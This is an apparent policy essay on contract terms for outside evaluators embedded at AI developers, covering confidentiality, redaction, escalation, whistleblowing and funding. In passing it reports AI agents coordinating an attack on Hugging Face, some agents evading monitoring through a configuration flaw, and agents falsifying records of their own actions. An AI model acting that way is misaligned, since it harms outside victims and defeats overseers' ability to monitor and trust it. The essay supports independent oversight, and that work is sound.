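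An evaluator's report on an AI developer would be even harder to protect, because its whole purpose is safety and the developer will usually have said so publicly. Charnock and colleagues warn that underlying documents, such as board minutes and incident reports, may also become open to legal demands once a developer has shared them with evaluators. This is a good reason for Anthropic to withhold legally privileged material from METR, though a company could also claim privilege for embarrassing documents that have little to do with legal advice.

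No contract between a developer and an evaluator can override a court order, but some terms reduce the damage:

- The evaluator tells the developer about any legal demand, unless the law forbids it, so that the developer can contest the demand.
- The evaluator asks for a protective order, in which the court limits who may see the material, or asks a regulator to treat it as confidential.
- The evaluator keeps only what the work requires and deletes the rest on a fixed schedule. Deletion must stop once a lawsuit looks likely, since courts punish the destruction of evidence.
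- The agreement states that none of this limits anyone's legal right to blow the whistle. Otherwise an evaluator might think that they had to notify the company before reporting it.

These terms are still unfair to developers that admit evaluators, because a developer that keeps them out has no such reports to hand over. This is a practical worry, since the Federal Trade Commission reportedly plans to question METR about the summer's incidents. Charnock and colleagues accept that it could discourage companies from taking part, but they think developers will largely have to bear the risk, because the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. They are right about the purpose, but only legislation could remove the unfairness, by protecting evaluators' files or by making every developer admit evaluators.

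### Where protection defeats observation

In most of the older settings, inspectors can appeal to someone if the host uses an escort to obstruct them. The ECB supervises the banks it inspects, an expert in a patent case can complain to the judge, and IAEA inspectors work under agreements between states. A voluntary evaluator has only a contract, which the developer can decline to renew. The same rules therefore give an AI developer more power over its visitors than they give a bank.

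Escorts are the clearest example. An engineer who knows that nobody has reviewed the monitoring alerts for a month will probably say that the process is working well if someone from the security department sits in on the interview. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. OpenAI's approved list of staff for Apollo could have a similar effect.

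Escorts make sense in a server room, where a visitor might touch something, but little sense in an interview, where their presence may keep employees from speaking freely. Evaluators can test for this by holding some interviews with an escort and some without. If employees raise concerns only when no escort is present, the evaluators should say so in their report.

Activity logs can also reveal what evaluators suspect to a manager who can see which files they opened. The developer could then prepare explanations or clean up a folder before the evaluators reached it. The company's security team could keep the logs and open them only if it suspected a breach. Managers of the teams under assessment should have no access to them.

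A developer's control over an evaluator's notes is even more dangerous. If the evaluator writes everything on the developer's laptop, the developer can read the notes as they are written and withhold them if the relationship ends badly. The evaluator would then have to argue from memory against a company that holds all the records. Charnock and colleagues mention controlling notes by having lawyers review them or by placing them in escrow with a third party. If the developer's lawyers review the notes, the developer still decides what the evaluator can keep.

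It is better to have a neutral party hold sealed copies of the record in escrow and release them when the evaluator writes the report or when the two sides disagree about what happened. Nobody would take secrets home, and the developer could not alter the record. A court could still demand the sealed copies, but a record that both sides can rely on is worth that risk.

Bans on working with more than one developer would do the most damage, because so few people can do the work. If evaluators had to rotate out after six months and wait a year before entering another developer, each would be available for six months in every eighteen. Keeping six evaluators, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, inside one company at all times would then take 18 people, and doing so at five companies would take 90. Without the waiting period, 30 would be enough for all five.

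Barring an evaluation organisation from working with competing developers would do more harm than barring individual evaluators from doing so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Under exclusive contracts, no single evaluator could have used such information to compare how the four companies control their own agents. Anthropic's limits on what METR's embedded team may see and share protect confidential information with less harm to outside evaluation.

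Developers that want more protection could ask evaluators not to take a job at a rival for a year, while still allowing them to evaluate rivals. Someone who joins a rival's research team can use what they know every day, whereas a visiting evaluator has far fewer chances to use it, and the rival will be logging everything they do.

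## Deciding what observers may publish and whom they may warn

Safeguards protect a developer's secrets while the evaluators work. Afterwards, some of what the evaluators learned has to be made public, because an assessment that only the company reads gives outsiders no more reason to trust the company. The developer and the evaluators therefore need to agree in advance how much to publish, who may change the text, and whom the evaluators may warn about a danger that cannot wait for a report.

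### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of public disclosure. They assume that the developer's staff receive the full findings in every case, so the levels differ only in what everyone else learns.

| Level | What the public gets | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No sign that a review took place | Almost nothing beyond the staff time that any review takes |
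| A notice | The developer's name, the purpose of the review and its dates | Awkward questions about what the evaluators found |
| A summary | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations, perhaps with a rating | Damage to its reputation and possible lawsuits if the findings are bad |
| A detailed report | All of that, plus methods, evidence, specific findings and open questions | The same exposure, a greater risk of revealing weaknesses or methods, and more text to check |

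A private review can still make a company safer, since its staff can fix what the evaluators found, but outsiders cannot know whether they did.

A notice that an evaluation took place may leave the public worse informed than no notice. Someone who reads that an independent evaluator spent six weeks at a company will tend to assume that the evaluator was satisfied. The White House accord requires no public report, so companies can stop at such a notice.

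Summaries cause problems when observers and the developer disagree about what is important. Suppose agents could have escaped from a test environment for a month, but none did. The developer can argue that the episode doesn't belong in a summary because nothing happened, even though it reveals more about the company's safeguards than a page of passed tests. A detailed report can include the episode, so that readers can judge the evidence for themselves and other developers can check for the same weakness.

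Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would then publish a response explaining which recommendations it will adopt and by when, and why it rejects the rest. This is the right goal, but five developers would need twenty reports a year, and very few organisations can write them. Two detailed reports a year with short updates in between would be more realistic for now, as long as serious incidents get their own reports.

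Some information should stay out of public reports whatever the developer wants. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as open as possible but withhold test material that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, methods of getting past a model's safeguards, and some of the test questions, so that future models cannot train on all of them. Evaluators can describe how they made a dangerous dataset without releasing it. They can also give more detail to governments and other trusted bodies than to the public, and the most detail to the developer, which has to fix the problems.

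ISED also asks evaluators to publish the uncertainty in their results. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. If the report leaves out the range, the rival's developer can present the difference as real in its marketing.

### How a narrow redaction right works

A redaction right lets the developer take certain kinds of information out of a report before publication. Amodei proposed four permitted grounds: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and the confidentiality of third parties. A developer could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Combined with the recommendations of Charnock and colleagues, the procedure would go roughly like this:

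1. The evaluators send the developer a draft.
2. Before a deadline, the developer points out factual errors, marks the passages it wants to remove and gives a permitted ground for each.
3. The evaluators correct the errors, then cut or reword the marked passages. They decide everything else, including the conclusions.
4. They publish the report with a statement of whether the cuts affect its conclusions. If the two sides still disagree about something, the report can include both views.

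Commercial sensitivity is the reason for cutting material that developers can most easily overuse. OpenAI and Anthropic are both seeking enormous valuations, and almost any bad finding could lower them. The ban on removing unfavourable findings is meant to stop developers from cutting passages on that basis, but a developer will rarely admit that it wants to cut a passage because it is embarrassing. One way to test the developer's reason is to ask whether it would have cut the same passage if the result had been good. If a company would publish that its software monitors 99% of agent activity, it can't plausibly call the figure a trade secret when it is 80%.

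Evaluators can often reword a passage instead of cutting it. For example, they can write that a configuration error let some agents avoid monitoring, which tells the public what it needs to know without naming the exact setting that disables the monitoring system.

The deadline stops a developer from holding up a report until interest in it has faded. METR and Redwood Research published their report on the Hugging Face attack ten days after their last visit to OpenAI, but their summary of OpenAI's monitoring system came out 72 days after that work ended. Some delay is reasonable if the company still has a flaw to fix, but the evaluators could publish the conclusion on time and hold back the technical details until an agreed date.

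The statement about cuts lets readers know whether anything important is missing. METR puts one at the top of its reports. In the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. METR used nearly the same wording in its report on four companies' internal agents. Such a statement does not account for every cut. Charnock and colleagues point out that some supporting context was cut from the four-company report without any mark to show where.

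Readers also have to trust the evaluator's judgement of what is important, but this is still better than trusting the developer's. The same method works for documents that a developer writes about itself. To review Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, beginning with their scope. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's staff saw five passages that Anthropic had left out of the public version, so readers at least know that someone outside the company has seen them.

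### Exit clauses and consent requirements

An exit clause lets the developer block publication of all findings, usually on condition that the public still learns the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues note that this may attract developers who would otherwise refuse to take part, and those developers would still receive the findings in private. But the public record becomes misleading. If ten developers host assessments and the four whose assessments go badly use their exit clauses, the public sees six reports, all of them reassuring.

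A consent requirement is stricter still, because the report stays private until the developer agrees to release it, and the developer can block publication by not replying. To use a redaction right, the developer has to act before a deadline and give reasons. To use an exit clause, it has to take a step that outsiders may notice.

Both arrangements also affect the reports that are published. An evaluator who has spent four months on an assessment may accept milder wording if the alternative is no report, and readers never see the earlier draft. The developer may therefore get most of what it wants without blocking a report.

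An exit clause is tolerable in a first pilot with a reluctant company, but it should expire after that pilot. If the developer uses the clause, the public notice should disclose this so that readers can tell a blocked report from a review that was always meant to be private.

### What the companies sought in October

Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But in mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators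 from working at two developers at once. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this was not an accurate description of all its discussions. It said it had told past evaluators that they controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

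Neither company denied the whole story. Anthropic's wording does not rule out that some discussions fit the description, and OpenAI could have wanted a great deal of control without a right to approve the full text. But Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and anyone close to a negotiation may have a reason to embarrass the other side. The change in Anthropic's position is easier to confirm, because on 15 October it announced terms for METR that matched its September promise.

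OpenAI's account of its standard practice did not match one of its recent arrangements. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions when they published their monitoring summary on 22 October, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, although they expected more transparency in future.

Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely put such clauses in contracts with other firms, and they do little harm when the firm supplies payroll software. But nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential, so the clause can cover the entire report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so.

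Anthropic openly reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by evaluators that are new to it, while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. A newcomer may well misread the data, and a company has good reason to want to catch that before publication. But a right to comment would let it do that, and a right to redact would protect its secrets, so neither concern justifies a power to stop the report.

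### The terms evaluators accepted in 2026

METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a very wide right to redact the report on their Hugging Face investigation. The two sides agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. If they could not agree on how to describe an important cut, the statement at the top of the report covered it.

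OpenAI used this power to limit how much of the agents' reasoning the public version could quote. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version for intellectual property reasons. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the name of an agent that had organised many of the others. Readers still learned that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. A company that wanted to hide the findings could have removed both facts under the same terms.

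The investigators disclosed that they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They also said they were conscious that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions. Even a perfect redaction clause would not have removed this pressure, because it came from the investigators' wish for OpenAI and other companies to invite evaluators again.

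Anthropic's October terms for METR are narrower. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted material. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep its requests modest, since an unjustified one could become a news story. According to Reuters, evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier have similar publication rights, but those in the lowest tier do not.

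Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI provides for two public reports, one on incentives in training and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

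Apollo also agreed to publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There are sensible reasons for such a rule. Employees misremember things, so a casual remark should be checked before it is published as fact. A formal attestation also puts the company on record, so a false one would be far more serious than an engineer's mistake. But evaluators talk to staff largely to learn what nobody has written down, and Apollo may have no independent way to prove what they say. The rule also exposes the employee. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm a fact, managers learn that someone mentioned it, and they may be able to guess who, because Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved.

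Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what is being investigated. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article's criticism is fair about staff. It is less fair about Apollo's written conclusions, which OpenAI cannot remove just because they are unfavourable.

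Transluce accepted a stricter limit than Apollo did. According to Mowshowitz, it cannot share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so this restriction could prevent Transluce from sharing the results that matter most.

### One bad finding under six sets of terms

Suppose an evaluator discovers, and system logs prove, that a developer's monitoring software missed 8% of its internal agents' actions for six weeks. Publishing the name of the setting that caused the gap would help attackers. An engineer tells the evaluator that a manager learned of the gap in the second week and postponed the fix. The developer wants the public to learn as little as possible.

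| Terms | What the developer can do | What a reader may learn |
|---|---|---|
| A report with an exit clause | Block the report | That an evaluator visited, why and when |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Refuse approval, or approve a milder text | Nothing, or the milder text |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face report | Cut the whole finding, because none of it is public | That OpenAI removed something important |
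| METR and Redwood's summary on monitoring | Cut whatever it considers sensitive | What is left, with no independent warning about the cuts |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Ask Apollo to cut the setting and some of the evidence, and decline to confirm the engineer's account | That the monitoring had a serious gap, how the cuts weaken the evidence, and that OpenAI declined an attestation |
| METR at Anthropic | Require METR to cut the setting, if it falls into an agreed category | The gap, its size and length, probably the manager's delay, and METR's opinion of the cut |

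The table shows how far a determined developer could go, but real developers have been less strict. Even under the restrictive terms of the monitoring assessment, METR and Redwood publicly disclosed a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. However, OpenAI said it had already fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, so it had less reason to object. A developer that still had an expensive problem to fix would be more tempted to use every power it had.

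The manager's delay is the hardest part of the finding to publish, and it matters more than the 8% because the manager knew about the failure and chose to leave it alone. To publish it under Apollo's terms, the evaluator would need something like a dated message in which the manager postponed the fix. METR's published terms at Anthropic, as Reuters and Infobae describe them, include no attestation rule, so METR could report the engineer's account and say how much weight to give it.

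### Whom evaluators may warn

An accurate report can still come too late. On the evening of 8 July, the agents in the Hugging Face incident set up the main message board they used to organise themselves, and more than 50 agents found it within a few hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in the attack. An evaluator who noticed the board on the first night would have had less than three days to get someone to shut it down.

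Evaluators therefore need a route for urgent warnings, which Charnock and colleagues call escalation. An informal approach works well when the company agrees that the problem is serious. METR's public account of its March assessment at Anthropic describes no formal procedure, yet Anthropic fixed one serious flaw within 24 hours of hearing about it. The flaw had prevented monitoring of subagents, the helpers that an AI agent starts to do part of its work. But if the company disagrees, evaluators who rely on an informal approach have nobody else to turn to.

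The simplest formal route is for evaluators to warn a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This person understands the systems and can act quickly. The warning also reaches someone outside the team being criticised, which might otherwise not pass it on. But the officer works for the same chief executive as everyone else, and may lack the authority to stop a valuable training run.

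If the officer does too little, the evaluators could go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body can overrule management if its members are independent enough to want to. But it meets too rarely to respond to an attack that unfolds over three days, so the agreement should name one member whom evaluators can reach at any hour.

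Warning a government body is the last resort. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could send it a largely unredacted report in cases such as a likely crime or an imminent danger to the public. The agreement would specify in advance which body, what counts as serious enough and what must still stay secret. Officials may have investigative powers that evaluators lack. But developers have good reason to fear this route, and many would refuse to take part if evaluators could easily use it. Charnock and colleagues accept that it will be difficult to establish while observation remains voluntary. Developers would more readily agree to it for a short list of emergencies than for "serious concerns" in general.

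That list should include an attack on someone outside the company. None of these routes reaches the victim. An evaluator who saw agents breaking into another company's servers would want that company to know within the hour, but a confidentiality agreement might forbid the evaluator to warn it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still reviewing its agents' activity and notifying affected organisations in October. An agreement could require the developer to warn a victim within a few hours and let the evaluators do so if the developer does not.

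Escalation would also have given more weight to the warnings OpenAI staff reportedly gave before the Hugging Face breach, because an evaluator who heard them could have taken them to the board.

### Legal safe harbour and whistleblowing

A legal safe harbour protects evaluators from legal action by the developer. In Charnock and colleagues' version, the developer promises by contract not to take such action over good-faith work within the agreed scope, including reporting findings through the agreed process. The idea comes from computer security, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their published policies as authorised and commit not to sue the researchers.

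The promise matters because good evaluation can look like an attack, for instance when an evaluator runs an agent that tries to avoid monitoring. Without protection, a nervous evaluator might choose an easier test or soften the conclusion. The contract should therefore list the permitted activities and state when the protection ends, for example if the evaluator copies model weights.

A safe harbour binds only the developer that offers it. If an evaluator's test agent escaped and entered another company's systems, that company could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring charges. A safe harbour also doesn't protect evaluators from the penalty they are most likely to face, which is that the developer doesn't invite them back.

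Whistleblowing differs from escalation because an individual decides to do it, possibly against the wishes of both the developer and their own employer. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from either. An evaluation organisation that depends on a developer for access may want to keep an employee quiet as much as the developer does. The agreement should preserve any legal rights the individual has and exempt such reports from its confidentiality terms. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this could expose developers to more liability, and that it is hard to define which information the protection should cover.

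The law does not fill this gap well. California's SB 53 was written to protect a frontier developer's own employees who assess safety risks and report serious dangers, so an evaluator employed by METR probably does not qualify.

Even OpenAI's employees got protection for speaking out late. In June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*, current and former OpenAI staff published an open letter complaining about the lack of whistleblower protections. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that a month earlier OpenAI had removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and let the company revoke stock options already granted.

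### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI says it dismissed all three for mishandling sensitive information.

Korbak had been the technical point of contact for the Hugging Face investigation. According to KJZZ, he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done or when. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI told Wang that her case concerned her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been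 unable to get the company to remove it.

Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI urged the company, in a letter to its safety oversight groups, to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they also feared that the company's communications about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety.

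In a reply quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what the three described in their letter. They said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it agreed with the letter about keeping AI models possible to monitor, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

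The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes the events before the dismissals. On 1 September, The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies being the source, and the three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said Wang's access to the email account was not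 in itself the problem.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who leaks the design of its best model, and disappearing messages make an innocent explanation hard to prove. But Korbak's job was to talk to METR, and he says OpenAI never told him which of those conversations had broken a rule. Others in similar jobs could conclude that it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

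Korbak told the Journal that this was already happening, and that colleagues were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but evaluators could check his claim by comparing how freely staff speak at different developers. The effect would be especially damaging under Apollo's agreement, which began a few weeks later and depends on conversations with OpenAI-approved staff.

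Korbak wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules could list the few subjects that are off limits and allow everything else, as Anthropic's rules for METR do. They could also give staff and evaluators an approved channel for their messages, with a neutral party keeping the record. If Korbak, Balesni and Greenblatt had used such a channel, OpenAI would have had either proof of a leak or no reason to suspect them.

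## Keeping terms equal between strong and weak parties

Rules of the kind Korbak wants would still differ from one evaluator to the next, because each evaluator negotiates alone. The four agreements OpenAI announced on the same day in November differ in length, scope, contact with staff and publication rights. Mother Jones objects to OpenAI being "able to dictate different terms to each assessor". "Dictate" is a little strong, since OpenAI says it developed its procedures with input from the evaluators. But in each agreement, only OpenAI could have found a replacement for the other party.

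### How unequal the parties are

METR is well funded for a non-profit. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The figures are not quite comparable because donors may pay commitments over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. That is about $64 million an hour, so METR raised in six months what Anthropic committed in a little over an hour. Many of Anthropic's payments aren't due for years, but the comparison gives a fair idea of how many lawyers each side can bring to a negotiation.

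METR's main problem is that it needs developers' permission, and more money would not solve that. A developer loses little by refusing access, without which an evaluator has nothing to report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. He expects this to get worse.

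Evaluators can also depend on developers for things other than fees. METR refuses donations even from frontier companies' employees, but it uses the companies' models heavily for free. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, promoting Anthropic's AI tools to large companies, and NPR noted that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Friendship can matter too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors with a desk and a badge go to the staff drinks on Friday and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends.

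Small developers have a different problem because a review costs about the same whatever the developer's size. Suppose that hosting six evaluators for four months costs $2 million, including computing power, legal work and the developer's staff time. A developer that spends $40 billion a year would use 0.005% of its budget, while one that spends $40 million would use 5% and might have to give up several engineers.

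A smaller company may not find an evaluator even if it has the money, because there are few evaluators and they sensibly want to see the most capable models first. Its larger rivals can then advertise their outside reviews to customers, who may assume that a company without one has something to hide. If common terms ignore this problem, they will shield the richest developers from competition, even while protecting evaluators from them.

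### Minimum terms and model contracts

Evaluators could agree not to accept terms below a shared minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, the standard behind the guidance that tests often need at least 20 business days. It sets out "minimum operating conditions" and lists questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest.

SecureBio had four days with Astra, a fifth of the time its evaluators would often need. AEF-1 did not get them more time, but SecureBio disclosed the shortfall to readers under AEF-1. In practice AEF-1 works as a disclosure rule, because an evaluator can accept worse conditions as long as it reports them.

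The forum asked for much more on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Its open letter had dozens of signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter set these conditions for embedded evaluators:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's internal assessors;
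- unhindered access to the board and other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish their results;
- protection from retaliation;
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view.

Having several evaluators at a company would help with bargaining as well as expertise. If a company has only one, it can replace a critic without any other evaluator there to notice. When there are several, an evaluator who softens a finding risks being contradicted by another.

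Conrad Stosz, who chairs the forum, is also head of governance at Transluce, so Transluce's agreement with OpenAI shows how far the conditions were met two months later. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI may ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and it must approve each member of the team. Transluce did better on access to the board, since it can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

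Transluce had good reasons to accept the terms, since it should learn more from six weeks inside OpenAI than from six weeks outside. But every evaluator can reason the same way, knowing that if it refuses, another may take its place. Minimum terms will hold only if enough evaluators refuse anything lower that the developer can't find a respectable substitute. That is possible because there are so few evaluators, though METR, Apollo and Transluce would probably have to act together.

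A model contract would make it easier to refuse terms below the minimum, because it states that minimum in clauses both sides can sign. It would also spare small evaluators and developers the cost of drafting their own agreement. Anyone who wanted different terms would have to propose the change openly.

Whoever writes the first widely used contract will have a lot of influence over later ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* already includes protocols for scoping, disputes, conversations with employees, cooling-off periods and publication. If other developers copy them, OpenAI's rule that it must attest to what its employees say could become the industry's default. A draft from the Evaluator Forum would be a better starting point for negotiations.

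Even a good model contract can allow unequal treatment through its annexes. Two developers could sign identical contracts but attach different definitions of "confidential information", one narrow and the other covering everything the company has not published. The model contract would also need to standardize that definition and the deadlines for answering requests.

### Publishing the terms

Publishing the terms takes almost no effort. Transluce's announcement, for example, lists the access, the payment arrangements, OpenAI's role in choosing staff, the route for disputes and the restrictions on publishing. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research negotiated a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its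 work, which it calls "meta-transparency".

Later evaluators can cite published terms in their own negotiations. An evaluator negotiating with Google or Meta can now point out that OpenAI lets Transluce go directly to a board committee, which makes it harder to call such access impractical. Developers can publish their terms too. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a laboratory can disclose who holds which powers inside it without waiting for competitors to do the same, and this is also true of its contracts with evaluators.

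A developer's lawyers can also read the announcements, and can cite Transluce's agreement not to publish results about internal-only models as normal practice. Without a minimum standard, publishing terms therefore tends to make them more alike but not better. An announcement may also leave out an awkward clause, so the parties should publish the contract itself, with cuts only for security.

### Choosing and paying evaluators through a neutral body

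All these measures leave the developer free to choose its evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate evaluators so that none stayed with one company for too long.

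They cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal in the early 2000s, as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored the fraud. Accenture's two roles at Anthropic have a similar structure, although nobody has accused it of being lenient with Anthropic. A fund with conflict-of-interest rules could send a different firm.

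Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would be $10 million to $50 million for each of the leading companies in 2025. Five companies paying an average of $30 million a year would give the fund $150 million, about twice what METR raised in six months. The formula would need adjusting, because a company that rents its chips records little capital spending. Counting rental agreements would fix this and could raise much more. For example, 0.05% of the upper estimate of Anthropic's computing agreements is nearly $260 million, though spread over several years.

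Pooling companies' contributions in a fund breaks the link between one evaluator's findings and one company's payments. The companies could still cut their contributions together after a bad year for all of them, so they should commit the money several years ahead. The fund can choose an evaluator but can't make a developer give it access, and a developer that disliked the choice could keep finding problems with security vetting. The fund could name three qualified evaluators and let the developer reject one without giving a reason, much as parties to an arbitration often choose an arbitrator. That works only where three qualified evaluators exist, and for some biological risks they may not.

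Philanthropy already lets several evaluators work without being paid by developers, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it unpredictable and too small. METR's recent fundraising makes the objection about size less convincing, at least for METR. Unpredictability is still a problem, especially for an organisation with one main donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million gift from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and another $3.3 million from it earlier that year. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, may be entirely free to publish what it likes, but it would be in financial trouble if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities. METR spreads this risk by taking money from foundations, individuals, pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

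Governments could also decide who counts as an evaluator. In 2025 the non-profit Fathom proposed that governments license "independent verification organisations" to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills based on this idea, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed both. Fathom's Andrew Freedman argues that evaluators who depend on big developers for revenue will otherwise "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence helps because a verifier then risks losing it as well as losing customers. But if developers can still choose among licensed verifiers and pay them directly, the most lenient verifier will still get more work. Licensing would be more effective if a neutral body assigned verifiers to developers.

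### If a concession to one developer extended to all

An apparently simple way to treat developers equally is to include a clause in every agreement that lets each developer claim any concession the evaluator grants to another. Trade treaties contain a similar rule, the most-favoured-nation clause. A member of the World Trade Organization that lowers a tariff for one country must generally lower it for all the other members. The analysis below considers how such a clause might work for AI evaluators and does not describe an existing proposal.

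A most-favoured-nation clause appeals to developers because it assures each of them that no rival got an easier deal. In trade, the clause extends lower tariffs to every country it covers, which is usually the aim. In an evaluation agreement, the evaluator's concessions are losses of access or of the freedom to publish, so the clause extends those losses to its agreements with every developer covered.

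| | Who decides what to publish | Which staff the evaluator may interview | Time on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | The evaluator | Anyone | 16 weeks |
| Developer B | The developer must approve | Anyone | 16 weeks |
| Developer C | The evaluator | An approved list | 6 weeks |
| All three, with the clause | The developer must approve | An approved list | 6 weeks |
| All three, with the clause and a floor | The evaluator | Anyone | 12 weeks |

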